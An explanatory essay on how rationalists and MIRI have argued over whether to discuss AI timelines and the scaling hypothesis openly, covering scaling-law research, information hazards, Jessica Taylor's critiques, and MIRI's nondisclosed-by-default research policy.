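# Truth-telling and strategic silence about AI capabilities in the rationalist community

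## The scaling hypothesis and the communities that debated it

Members of the rationalist community, a movement that grew up around a handful of internet blogs, have argued for years about how openly to discuss progress in artificial intelligence. Many of them believe that advanced AI could kill everyone. Some also believed, earlier than most people did, that it might arrive soon, and feared that explaining why would make it arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare. In this dispute, strategic silence means choosing not to state a belief because doing so might speed up AI. Such silence conflicts with the unusually high value the same people place on open argument and accurate public belief.

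### The rationalists and their neighbours

The movement's main forum is LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 as an offshoot of the group blog Overcoming Bias. The other centre is Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, formerly Slate Star Codex. Yudkowsky's early essays, known as the Sequences, teach people to hold beliefs with degrees of confidence, revise them by the rules of probability when evidence comes in, and watch for systematic errors in thinking, or cognitive biases.

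Rationalists distinguish epistemic rationality, or forming true beliefs, from instrumental rationality, or acting to achieve one's aims. The two usually go together, but they can conflict in the dispute over AI, because an argument might inform everyone who hears it and still defeat the aims of the person who made it.

The community judges forecasters by their calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If someone gives a 70% chance to each of a hundred events, about seventy of them should occur. This standard applies to speech as much as to thought, because other people can't score forecasts or correct arguments they never hear.

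Yudkowsky also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its early work concerned how to design "friendly" AI and the pace of technological change. MIRI once stopped publishing most of its new research, but by 2023–2024 its leaders had concluded that further AI development would by default lead to human extinction, and they turned to policy and public communication. The rationalist community overlaps heavily with effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good.

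The overlap extends to the staff of AI companies. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) reported the OpenAI research that supplied the figures used in the scaling debate. The people they thanked for discussions and comments on drafts included Paul Christiano, who then worked on AI safety at OpenAI; Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI timelines for Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism; and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The acknowledgement shows that some of the people most worried about AI were in conversation with the people scaling it up, but it is thin evidence of influence because it doesn't record what anyone advised.

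### Scaling laws and the scaling hypothesis

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are the numbers inside it, to improve its predictions. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. A scaling law is an empirical formula relating loss to the model's size, the amount of training data and the amount of computation used in training.

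Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Where neither the data nor the length of training held a model back, they found that

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (excluding those that encode the vocabulary) and N_c is a fitted constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, which lowers it by about 5%. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase in N, reduce the loss to about 59% of its starting value. These figures date from January 2020 and come from one kind of network and one collection of web text.

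The result was important because the trend was so regular, even though five percent per doubling is a small improvement. The trend held over more than six orders of magnitude with no sign of deviating at the upper end, and the network's shape (many thin layers or a few wide ones) hardly mattered. A laboratory could therefore estimate what a much larger model would achieve before paying for it.

Kaplan and colleagues also advised using most of any extra computation to make models larger. With ten times the computation, they recommended about five times the parameters and only twice the data. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded instead that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the disagreement to the earlier team's use of one fixed training schedule for every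 model. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which was trained with the same amount of computation.

A scaling law concerns prediction error, while the scaling hypothesis is the much bolder claim that neural networks become generally capable mainly by growing larger and training with more data and computation. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower prediction error would bring better performance on tasks people care about, and they had no solid theory of why their laws held. They also calculated that their formulas would contradict each other at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and so had to fail by then.

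Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist with a wide rationalist readership, made the best-known attempt to cross that distance. *The scaling hypothesis* (Branwen, 2020) argued from what it takes to predict text well. A model that learns to predict text one character at a time starts by guessing blindly, with an error of 8 bits per character. Learning which letters are common reduces the error to about 5 bits, and learning words and punctuation reduces it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the sentences begin to make sense. Humans have an error of about 0.7 bits.

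The remaining gap between the model and a human reader consists of rare, difficult cases. Branwen's example is a sentence about a woman called Janelle who eats ice cream "because he likes sweet things". No human reader would miss the slip, but a model that always gets such pronouns right improves its average by less than 0.02 bits per character. Keeping track of which characters in a story are dead, or knowing that ice cream put in a freezer will not melt, improves the average even less. So a model that closed this gap would have had to learn something very like reasoning, because nothing else would predict those cases.

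This argument gives a reason to think that a model with human-level loss would be intelligent, but concluding that larger models will reach that loss requires extrapolating the scaling laws. Branwen conceded in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that the argument alone had never convinced him, because the necessary text might not exist or the networks might stop improving long before reaching human-level loss. He found GPT-3 more persuasive because it was over a hundred times larger than its predecessor and its loss still matched the predicted trend. Even then, he knew of nobody who had made quantitative predictions about which abilities would appear at which model size.

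Branwen separated a strong form of the hypothesis from a weak one. The strong form holds that once researchers have a simple design that scales, they need only keep enlarging it. The weak form, which he attributed to Google's laboratory DeepMind, holds that researchers must still invent the right algorithms piece by piece, and that scale then makes each piece powerful. If the weak form is right, the valuable secrets are algorithms, whereas under the strong form there is not much to hide except the belief itself. Branwen described OpenAI as betting on that belief, "an important truth which is a secret". He thought its rivals had the hardware and the money but lacked the conviction.

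### From GPT-2 to the present

- 2019: OpenAI releases GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. In the same year rationalists dispute in public whether secrecy about AI timelines is justified.
- January 2020: Kaplan and colleagues publish their scaling laws.
- 28 May 2020: The paper on GPT-3 appears. The model has 175 billion parameters and can pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions. Branwen's essay bears the same date, though he went on adding to it for months.
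- March 2022: Hoffmann and colleagues publish their revision.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, which puts a descendant of GPT-3 in front of the general public.

In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (May 2022), Branwen recalled that the GPT-3 paper came out "to no fanfare and much scoffing", and that within two years several organisations had built their own versions while critics called the result obvious. Branwen advocated scaling and was describing his opponents, so his account is probably somewhat biased.

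LessWrong users were soon debating whether OpenAI was raising or lowering the risk of catastrophe. Some complained that its work shortened the time left before dangerous AI arrived. Others replied that anyone with enough money could scale up existing designs, so the danger already existed, and early demonstrations at least let people see it coming.

Branwen was right about scaling when few people were, but wrong about how the industry would respond. In 2020 he thought it unlikely that GPT-3 would change many research programmes, "much less kick off an 'arms race'", and in 2022 he expected the large companies to be too frightened of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. He later called the second forecast his most important mistake, since ChatGPT had panicked those companies into a race, and in October 2025 he added a note to the original essay accepting that the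 arms race had, roughly, come. Judging how much a disclosure would speed up AI development requires forecasting what companies will do when they hear an argument or see a demonstration.

In 2020 GPT-3 impressed Branwen by writing JavaScript tutorials that mostly worked. By late 2026 AI systems were doing much of the programming at the companies that build them.

### Information hazards

The vocabulary for the case against disclosure comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. A fact can be an information hazard and still be well worth publishing, and Bostrom thought the best response to such a hazard is often to ignore it.

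He sorted hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as making a bomb from nuclear fission, which may be enough for a developer who can work out the rest. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a potent idea that is already public. This last category bears directly on scaling, because OpenAI had published its scaling laws months before Branwen wrote about them. By this reasoning, an essay could do harm even if it only discussed a published paper.

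Bostrom added that merely showing something is possible can prompt others to repeat it. Branwen's essay quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who made a similar point about the atomic bomb. Wiener thought the largest single piece of information anyone could make public about the bomb was that it existed. GPT-3 was such a demonstration. But if Branwen's account of the scoffing is fair, competitors can take some time to act on a public demonstration.

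Bostrom's catalogue also contains arguments for openness. Attempts at concealment can backfire, since an adversary who notices them may conclude that the hidden idea is valuable. Bostrom also described a norm hazard, the risk that norms of truth-seeking and truthful reporting will decay if people make convenient exceptions. He suggested that this might be the strongest reason for an uncompromising commitment to free speech and inquiry. The wiki of the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site with close ties to LessWrong, uses Bostrom's definition and includes a warning that excessive control of information is also dangerous.

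### Four things a person might disclose

People arguing about whether to "talk about timelines" often conflate four kinds of disclosure that carry quite different risks: a predicted date, the reasons for it, a technical method, and a measurement of an existing system.

A date is a statement of someone's AI timeline, meaning their probability distribution over when AI will match or exceed humans at most work. If a person says only "even odds by 2040", competitors learn almost nothing about how to build AI, though the statement may draw attention to the field. Listeners also have little to evaluate apart from the speaker's track record.

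In this history, the main reason behind forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive is the scaling hypothesis. A listener needs the reasons for a forecast in order to check it or argue with it. But sharing them can be dangerous, because a reason to expect powerful AI soon is very often also a reason to believe that a particular way of building it will work. Bostrom calls this kind of danger an idea hazard.

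A technical method is something an engineer can apply, such as Hoffmann and colleagues' rule for dividing a computing budget between parameters and data, or an unpublished trick that makes training cheaper. The danger from such methods is closer to a data hazard.

A capability evaluation measures what an existing system can and cannot do, such as how well GPT-3 does arithmetic or translates English. It need not reveal how developers built the system, but a striking result shows every rival that the capability is achievable.

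Real publications mix the four. Branwen's essay consists mostly of reasons and contains no new method, though it includes a rough date from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had expected the first systems approaching human ability in the 2020s. The 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues gives no date, but it combines measurements of trained models with a method for allocating computation. A rule that permitted measurements and forbade methods would have allowed only part of that paper, and the graphs in that part would still have shown the strongest reason to bet on larger models.

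## The case for discussing timelines in public

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, doubted that powerful AI was near. Her July 2019 essay, *The AI Timelines Scam*, is one of the best-known pleas for open discussion of AI timelines. Many of the people she had worked with expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do, within twenty years. Taylor suspected that political motives partly explained this expectation. She also thought that discussing AI strategy in private protected it from criticism.

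### What Taylor called a scam

Taylor described conversations about AI risk in which people argued that other groups, such as DeepMind or China, would build AGI soon and wouldn't take care to make it safe. "We" therefore had to build it first, they argued, and had to discuss our plans in private so that the others didn't get the wrong ideas. She thought people who argued this way had little evidence and relied on "scary stories, not historically validated threat models".

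People who keep their plans private because they think AGI is near can end up reasoning in a circle, since their secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether AGI is near. An outsider who is told that the reasons for this belief are too dangerous to share can't tell whether the secret evidence is strong, weak, or nonexistent.

The more familiar worry about strategic silence is that insiders know AI is coming soon but say nothing, which leaves everyone else complacent. Taylor instead feared that insiders had talked each other into expecting AI too early. Secrecy can cause both problems, because it keeps outsiders from learning what insiders know and critics from correcting insiders' mistakes. Open discussion does not necessarily favour the person who asks for it. AI has advanced so quickly that Taylor's doubts look weaker now than they did in 2019, and a fuller public exchange would have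 given her opponents a chance to persuade her.

A commenter who worked at MIRI, but was writing in a personal capacity, found the accusation too vague to answer because Taylor seemed to be making a modest claim and a sweeping one at the same time. The commenter agreed that tech executives who expected a technological "singularity" within ten years were probably carried away by enthusiasm, but didn't think it followed that anyone should openly discuss strategy for a dual-use technology, one with both good and harmful uses.

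The MIRI employee also had an innocent explanation for some of what Taylor had noticed. People act on small probabilities when delay could do harm, as someone might if they thought they had a 5% chance of Lyme disease. Similarly, a researcher who gives AGI only a modest chance of arriving within ten years may spend nearly all their effort preparing for that case, because preparations for a later arrival can wait. Onlookers then assume the researcher thinks AGI will most likely arrive within ten years. Another participant cautioned that people should work out the probability of every outcome before deciding how much weight to give each in planning.

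If the MIRI employee was right, some of the "short timelines" that Taylor objected to were priorities rather than forecasts. That would partly clear the people she accused. The possible confusion is also a good reason to publish the numbers, because without them nobody can tell whether a short timeline is a forecast or a priority.

The same commenter defended private discussion as a way to catch mistakes. Someone who thinks that two technologies will combine into something powerful might learn from a colleague that others have tried it and failed. The commenter thought public discussion might not do much better. But a lot depends on who takes part, because people who already agree that AGI is near are badly placed to find the flaws in each other's reasoning.

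### Should the public have better beliefs about AI strategy?

A defender of openness in the same discussion offered a general argument. By "the public" this commenter meant the people who would take an intellectual interest in ideas about AI strategy if they could see them, and was not proposing a mass campaign. The argument has four steps:

1. Either the public should have better beliefs about AI strategy than it has now, or it should have worse ones, or its present beliefs are exactly right for it.
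2. Anyone who wants the public to have better beliefs should favour public discussion. Some discussions will do harm, but the good ones will outweigh them.
3. Anyone who wants the public to have worse beliefs needs a good argument for that. Without one, the public has reason to think that this person is not acting in its interest and is probably acting against it.
4. There are strong reasons, before looking at any particular case, to expect better beliefs to be better for everyone. People do stupid things because they have bad strategic beliefs, and rivals who can't see each other's plans get scared. Nations often spy on one another partly to reduce the uncertainty that can cause needless arms races and pre-emptive strikes.

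The commenter didn't pursue the possibility that the public's present beliefs, mistakes included, are already the most useful ones for it to hold. That seems hard to defend, since it would take remarkable luck.

The commenter accepted that there are often good reasons to keep specific technical details of a dangerous technology secret. They also allowed that a time might come to stop discussing some strategic topics, if someone could make a good public argument for stopping. So of the four kinds of disclosure, this argument covers dates and the general reasons behind them, but not technical methods.

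The second step is weaker than it looks because, even if public discussion does more good than harm overall, a careful person might do better by having the useful discussions in public and the harmful ones in private. The argument can therefore support a presumption of openness, with the burden of proof on whoever wants to withhold something, but it can't show that every discussion should be public.

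A critic with no ties to MIRI objected to the claim in the fourth step. The claim rests on a prior, a degree of belief held before looking at the specific evidence. The critic pointed out that it would sound just as sensible with practically any other subject in place of "AI strategy". Specific evidence can easily outweigh a presumption that general.

The critic imagined an AI researcher, Alice, who thinks, probably for particular reasons, that a certain topic is dangerous to discuss. If she can't explain those reasons without discussing the topic, she can neither share what she knows nor explain why she won't. People who don't already trust her may decide that she is lying or rationalising to gain status. If she is honest and right, they are punishing her for knowing something. The critic worried that such pressure could also affect the amount and quality of her research. The critic argued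 that someone like Alice might exist, but admitted not knowing whether anyone was really in her position.

One commenter replied that Alice has other options. She can make her case in the abstract, with hypothetical or historical examples. She can also give the dangerous information to Carol, whom both she and the doubter trust, and Carol can report how dangerous it is. If Alice refuses to do either, there is still a small chance that she is right, but she should expect her reputation to suffer. The commenter suspected that such a refusal would more likely come from clique behaviour than from simple selfishness.

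Carol is a good solution if the two sides can find her, but that may be difficult in a small field, where most people who could judge the danger of an idea about AI already belong to one camp or the other. Taylor later mentioned another way to show that one has secret knowledge. In *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), an essay about her time at MIRI, she noted that mathematicians of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries kept their methods secret but used them to win public contests. She complained that people who claimed or hinted at secret knowledge of AI didn't use it to win bets. A bet on when AGI will arrive may take decades to settle, but people can also bet on what AI will be able to do next year.

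Another commenter objected that strategy and technical detail don't separate so neatly. A strategy that stresses biosecurity implies something about how the risks of biology compare with those of other sciences. The commenter also told a story about the Space Shuttle. The United States justified the programme as a way to save money, which it clearly wouldn't do. Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were rational, inferred that the Shuttle must have some secret use, and built a copy to be ready for it. If there had been a secret use, the Soviets might well have found it by asking what the Americans knew, but in the commenter's account there was none. The Soviets copied an expensive vehicle because they had no believable explanation for why the Americans wanted it, which is the sort of misunderstanding that the defender of openness had warned about.

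### Four costs of a poor public discussion

The most practical case for openness came from a commenter replying to the MIRI employee's main argument, that announcing which technologies might fit together to produce AGI would help someone combine them. The commenter accepted that this was a real drawback of openness, but argued that a lack of good public discussion about timelines also has four serious drawbacks.

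Without public discussion of timelines, safety researchers are more likely to be wrong about how and when AI will arrive, which makes their work less relevant. Someone who accepts the scaling hypothesis has good reason to study existing neural networks, while someone who expects AGI to need a new mathematical theory may study something else. One commenter was sceptical of any reasoning that people hadn't written down and exposed to public scrutiny.

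Second, people waste effort because each newcomer has to reconstruct the arguments for short or long timelines, work out why others hold their views, and decide whom to trust.

The third cost is a lack of common knowledge, which is something that everyone knows, knows that others know, and so on. Suppose that twenty researchers each privately think AGI is ten years away and would back a joint call for caution. If none of them has said so openly, each may stay quiet because they expect to stand alone. All twenty could learn each other's views in private conversations and still not be confident that the whole group would act.

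Fourth, safety research loses credibility with outsiders, including other AI researchers. Someone who hears a startling claim and can't find the argument for it will often conclude that there isn't one.

Nobody in the discussion measured these harms, and some are probably much larger than others. Duplicated effort is a nuisance, but if most of a small field is working on the wrong problem, it may lose years it can't recover.

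The commenter also argued that the more likely the reasoning behind a forecast is to be wrong, the less a competitor gains by reading it. Predicting technology is very hard, and the commenter saw no compelling reason to think that safety researchers were better than thoughtful machine-learning researchers at predicting how AI would reach human level. The MIRI employee mostly agreed.

A little arithmetic shows how much the point can support. Let p be the probability that an idea about how to reach AGI is correct. Let H be the harm of publishing it if it is correct, and B the benefit of having others expose the mistake if it is wrong. Leaving everything else aside, publication is worthwhile when

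pH < (1 − p)B

If the harm and the benefit are equal, publishing makes sense whenever the idea is more likely wrong than right. If the harm is ten times the benefit, it makes sense only when the idea has less than a 1 in 11 chance (about 9%) of being right. So someone who thinks that faster AI development could kill everyone can accept the commenter's point about error and still refuse to publish a fairly speculative idea. The formula leaves out that a correct idea can help safety researchers and that competitors may find it anyway, both of which favour publication.

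The commenter also saw the current choice as very similar to one from about two decades earlier, when people worried about AI could have kept quiet about recursive self-improvement, the idea that an AI might redesign itself to become more capable and then repeat the process. Publishing the idea might have encouraged somebody to build such a system, but the commenter thought that publishing had clearly been the right decision.

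The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because hardly anyone in 1999 could have done much with the idea of a self-improving AI, while by 2019 a company that became convinced of the scaling hypothesis could act on it at once by buying more computers. The case for openness is stronger when few people can act on an idea.

For people who still worried about revealing too much, the commenter suggested publishing a probability distribution but withholding the most sensitive reasons for it. This would help most with building common knowledge and less with correcting mistaken research, since critics would not see all the reasons.

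### Taylor's account of working at MIRI

Taylor later described what private discussion of timelines had been like for someone who disagreed. *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) records her memories of MIRI and of the circle around the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a closely linked nonprofit that taught reasoning skills in workshops.

She recalled that at a conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar in early 2017, another attendee remarked that a "short timelines bug" was going around. A prominent researcher was apparently persuading people that human-level AGI would arrive in five to fifteen years. Leaders at MIRI and CFAR also shortened their timelines. One person noticed that his estimates only got shorter, and decided to make the whole revision at once. This is sound practice by rationalist standards, since someone who can predict which way they will revise a belief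 should already have revised it. But it also lets a person adopt a much shorter timeline without having seen any new evidence that they could show to a sceptic.

MIRI then became very secretive about its research, according to Taylor. It told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, because anyone on a secret project might have to reveal that the project existed. Instead, they were to talk to an executive, who would put people with similar projects in touch.

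Around this time, Taylor considered writing a blog post estimating when AI would arrive. Someone she doesn't name discouraged her, saying that a real conversation about the subject among rationalists would make AI come sooner, which would be more dangerous. Taylor compared the unwritten post with AI forecasting work she did later, and invited readers to judge how dangerous it was.

That objection is broader than a ban on publishing methods. Taylor expected AGI to take longer than her colleagues did, and an essay arguing that AGI is far away is unlikely to send companies racing to build it. The danger, if there was one, must have come from the replies, where people with shorter timelines would have had to explain their reasoning. If the objection is right, nobody can safely argue for long timelines in public either, because a good reply might reveal sensitive information. Sceptics then either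 stay silent or get no answer, and in both cases people with short timelines never have to defend their view.

Taylor also recalled that colleagues pressed her hard to believe that AGI was coming soon, and that she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI even in the abstract, without describing any new algorithm. One member of the community told her that if she expected AGI to take a long time, she must think she was better than Yudkowsky at "meta-rationality", roughly the skill of judging how to reason. Taylor added in a note that Yudkowsky himself would strongly reject that way of settling the question.

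In *Occupational Infohazards*, Taylor wrote that people at MIRI constantly encouraged her to think about the harm that publishing on AI might do, including publishing an estimate of when it would arrive, but not to think equally hard about the benefits of publishing or the harm of concealment. She didn't object to weighing the benefits of secrecy, but she thought MIRI put secrecy ahead of making research progress at a decent pace. She considered this a losing strategy for anyone who wanted safety work to keep up with the rest of AI. She also complained that MIRI withheld the information that staff and donors needed to judge its claims, and then the information they needed to judge whether the secrecy was justified.

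Nate Soares, who had been Taylor's boss at MIRI, replied publicly but didn't address the blog post. He thought she was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them, but he recognised some of the conversations and felt she had misunderstood or misconstrued him. He said the two had regularly miscommunicated before she left MIRI. He was also uneasy about replying, in case criticism from a former employer discouraged others from speaking up.

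Taylor wrote that, in a disputed conversation about timelines, Soares told her the pieces needed to make AGI were probably already available and someone only had to put them together. Soares answered that he hadn't meant to call this highly probable. Taylor recorded his correction in her essay but maintained that her interpretation had been reasonable at the time. The other person in what appears to be the same conversation remembered Taylor arguing that AGI wouldn't arrive in their lifetimes, and making the remark in exasperation after failing to persuade her that a confident forecast of long timelines also needs positive evidence. The point about evidence is fair, because saying that AGI won't arrive for fifty years is as much a prediction as saying it will arrive within ten.

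Taylor was recalling private conversations from about four years earlier, and Soares's reply gives reason to be careful with her reports of exactly what people said. Her account is better evidence that at least one researcher felt unable to argue for long timelines, which is what matters most here. Readers of her account disagreed about whether the blog post could have done any harm. Some found it hard to believe that a forum post could noticeably speed up AI, while another thought that talk of short timelines had helped push OpenAI towards scaling.

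### From timelines to plain speaking about danger

MIRI later became more open. Around 2022, a staff member explained why it was releasing a draft that Yudkowsky had written in 2017. The staff member said MIRI had become less sure of the best route to a good future, and now thought success was more likely if the wider community had "much more candid and honest conversations". This fits the earlier point about error, because people who doubt their own plan have more to gain from letting others criticise it.

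The argument for candour then shifted from when AI would arrive to how dangerous it was and what governments should do. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture criticised people in AI safety who privately wanted a halt to the race towards AGI but publicly asked for milder measures. Such people often defended their moderation as a way to keep their influence, but Leahy and Alfour considered it dishonest. Their complaint is linked to common knowledge. If everyone who wants a halt asks for something weaker, each of them will see little public support for a halt and take that as a reason to continue doing so.

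Soares, whose institute Taylor had accused of excessive secrecy, made a related argument in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He urged people, including those who work on AI policy, to state their real concerns plainly. In his experience, listeners respond better to someone who presents the danger as a sensible worry than to someone who seems embarrassed by it.

Taylor wanted more disclosure in 2019 than either essay calls for. The essays defend telling people one's conclusions about the danger, which can include a date, and explaining why powerful AI would be dangerous, but neither requires anyone to explain which technical approach will produce it. Someone could follow the advice in both and announce that AI may well kill everyone within ten years, while refusing to say why they expect it so soon. Taylor would have found that claim as hard to check as the private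 ones.

Critics of bluntness worry that it uses up credibility. In 2023, after prominent scientists and executives had publicly warned of extinction, one contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum feared that the campaign had succeeded too early. The contributor thought dangerous AI was probably more than ten years away, and imagined the public looking back from 2028. By then AI would have brought many benefits and some harms, but nothing close to a catastrophe, and the warnings would look silly. Politicians who had risked their reputations on them would be reluctant to do so again, just as the most dangerous period was beginning.

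Others replied that AI would keep improving in impressive ways, so few people would dismiss the warnings as a false alarm. The contributor accepted this as a strong counterargument. One participant still expected useful and apparently harmless systems to make people less willing to believe in the danger, however impressive those systems were. Progress since 2023 has been fast enough that the first reply looks right about the technology, but it is still unclear how the public will react to years of warnings without a disaster.

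The contributor's main remedy was for speakers to be more candid about uncertainty. They should say that nobody knows when AI capable of causing extinction will arrive, that it could well take more than a decade, and that preparation has to start now because it will take a long time. This advice is compatible with what Leahy, Alfour and Soares wanted, as long as speakers believe what they are saying. It is harder to follow in an interview than in an essay. A scientist might tell a reporter that there is a 20% chance of such an AI within ten years, then see a headline that includes the ten years but not the 20%.

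## The case for keeping quiet about ideas that speed up AI

The MIRI employee who answered Taylor in 2019 posts under the name Vaniver. His main reason for caution was that if timelines are short because technologies X and Y fit together neatly, saying so may prompt someone to combine them.

Publishing an argument for short timelines can help make it true, even if no one means harm. An engineer who reads the argument might have a free month and find the combination it describes interesting, and Vaniver thought that one more scientist working on a problem like this does speed up progress. Most forecasts, such as an astronomer's warning about an approaching asteroid, don't affect what they predict.

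Vaniver cited the atomic bomb as a precedent. Whether nuclear weapons were possible was once a technical question, and some physicists had private information about it, including hunches from experience. He thought that discussing the question openly would have been harmful and that secrecy was sensible.

### Why the reasons for secrecy are hard to state

Vaniver favoured writing more publicly about the difficulty of writing publicly, but thought it would always be somewhat odd. He imagined having five reasons for keeping a discussion private, only three of which he could easily state. If he gave those three, his listeners might think they had heard the whole case and reject it, whereas if he said only that the considerations on balance favoured silence, they would at least know they hadn't heard it.

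Another commenter accepted that some discussions should be private but asked why anyone would want a discussion about privacy to be private. Vaniver gave the example of a student who hopes to work for governments as a policy analyst and avoids commenting on a controversial subject, believing that governments care about applicants' past opinions. Saying "I want to hide my views on this" under their own name would do similar damage, because it would reveal that the student has something to hide.

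An AI researcher may be in the same position. If she announces that she won't discuss a particular way of training neural networks, she tells her competitors where to look. But as Vaniver pointed out, the student can safely defend the general practice of keeping some opinions private, because it is now common. An AI researcher can also defend a general policy of secrecy without revealing any particular secret, as MIRI had done the year before.

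### MIRI closes its research

In November 2018, MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety (Soares, 2018, *2018 Update*).

The research aimed at what MIRI called deconfusion, which means being able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. Soares's example was infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but doesn't confuse a well-taught student today. MIRI wanted similar clarity about what it means to aim a powerful AI at a goal. It was also looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the usual procedure for training neural networks.

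Soares used two comparisons to explain why such work might be dangerous. Interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors in calculations, makes computers more trustworthy but no faster. He thought a theory of safe AI that resembled it should be shared as widely as possible. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning methods that can. Soares couldn't tell which of the two MIRI's results would resemble, and he thought it could take a long time to find out, so he favoured delays, "potentially very long" ones.

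He also argued that secrecy helped people think. Researchers who knew that an insight might someday speed up AI had begun to flinch from having insights at all. They reported thinking more freely at MIRI retreats where everyone understood that discussions would stay private. The new policy let them share an idea with colleagues first and worry about its dangers only if somebody wanted to publish it. This evidence is self-reported by MIRI's staff, though the effect is easy to believe.

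Some of Soares's reasons had nothing to do with danger. Explaining half-formed ideas takes time, and he doubted that outsiders got much from them. He compared MIRI's work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who understood much about electromagnetism before James Clerk Maxwell turned it into a few equations that anyone could use. *On MIRI's new research directions*, a short response posted soon afterwards, called the policy "quite sensible" for the sake of focus alone. But wanting to focus is a reason to postpone writing up results, not to hide finished ones.

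Soares's fear of speeding up AI also depended on timelines differently from Vaniver's. If deep learning was already close to AGI, a new theory of optimisation would have little time to influence it, so secrecy would matter less. Soares wanted a policy that would also be safe if AGI was far off. Vaniver's argument is strongest when AGI is close, since X and Y already exist and somebody only has to combine them.

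Soares expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit and assess researchers, help people elsewhere, get useful criticism and persuade donors that its work was worth supporting. He also expected that keeping secrets would take effort and strain relationships. The longer MIRI waited to release a result, the less time others would have to build on it and the more likely they would be to waste effort rediscovering it.

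Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that it was useful for a research organisation to try this, if only because it would show the community the consequences.

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the non-public project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He didn't know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. MIRI was still keeping most of its other research private by default. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee confirmed that MIRI had closed its research for fear of hastening AI more capable than humans. The employee also said that an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing".

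A critic in that discussion complained that donors couldn't judge an organisation that hid most of its work. The critic suggested that if some projects were too dangerous to describe, MIRI could at least say what kind of projects they were and how many hours went into them. The employee replied that fear of speeding up AI wasn't why MIRI didn't publish full lists of its outputs. By then, the institute had shifted its focus from research to policy and public communication, as MIRI (2024) had announced.

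The failure of the 2017 programme doesn't show that secrecy was a mistake, because ambitious research usually fails and nobody ran an open version for comparison. It does suggest that the secret work was less dangerous than MIRI feared, since a theory that doesn't work is unlikely to help anyone build AGI. If the work had been public, an outsider might have found the problem sooner, and later researchers would know which approaches MIRI had already tried.

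### Treating the scaling hypothesis as a secret

MIRI was hiding its own discoveries, but the scaling hypothesis was a different kind of secret, since the evidence for it was public.

In 2020, LessWrong users discussed whether GPT-3 had revealed an "AI overhang", in which companies have the money and hardware for far larger systems but haven't built them. One reader asked why Google, which had invented the type of network behind GPT-3, hadn't already trained something much bigger in private. Branwen answered, as he had in his essay, that Google's labs lacked OpenAI's conviction about scaling.

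Another reader was unsure whether it was good for Branwen's explanation to get much attention. The reader thought that OpenAI was more altruistic than a typical AI research group, and that the comment was in effect "a persuasive essay for why other groups should compete with them". The reader didn't dispute the explanation or ask Branwen to delete it. In Bostrom's terms, the comment was an attention hazard, and a better explanation would have been more hazardous.

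Someone replied that technology executives hardly needed a forum comment to wonder why a competitor had something they lacked. OpenAI had just let outside developers use GPT-3, so everybody could see the evidence. A third participant pointed out that people often fail to act on ideas that are easy to think of. Carmakers could have decided at any time in the previous fifteen years that electric cars were the future, but they were slow to switch.

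The carmaker example can support either side. If large companies ignore obvious facts for years, one forum comment probably won't persuade them. But anything that did persuade them would make a big difference, because they have so much money and hardware ready to use.

The person who chose the post for LessWrong's list of recommended reading similarly worried that promoting the idea of an overhang might encourage companies to scale up without concern for safety. After talking to several people, this person decided the extra risk was small and recommended the post.

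*Just Pivot to AI*, a forum post from March 2023, made the strictest case for keeping quiet about scaling. It argued that while the scaling hypothesis was a secret, doing anything that might convince more people of it was extremely risky and "very unethical". The author knew that the proof was already public but, like Branwen, called the hypothesis a secret because few people believed it. On this view, even an impressive AI project was unacceptable, since it might persuade someone who saw it.

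The author rejected the excuse that OpenAI was going to convince everybody anyway, because until recently there had been some hope that OpenAI would stop. By March 2023 that hope was gone. In the author's account, it took ChatGPT to convince Meta's researchers, an arms race had begun, and the remaining doubters would soon be convinced too. The author had previously told people not to work on AI at all, but now thought it worthwhile to work on AI projects and try to steer the technology. The author still thought that advancing capabilities at the leading companies was probably bad, because one big technical improvement could use up a lot of the remaining time.

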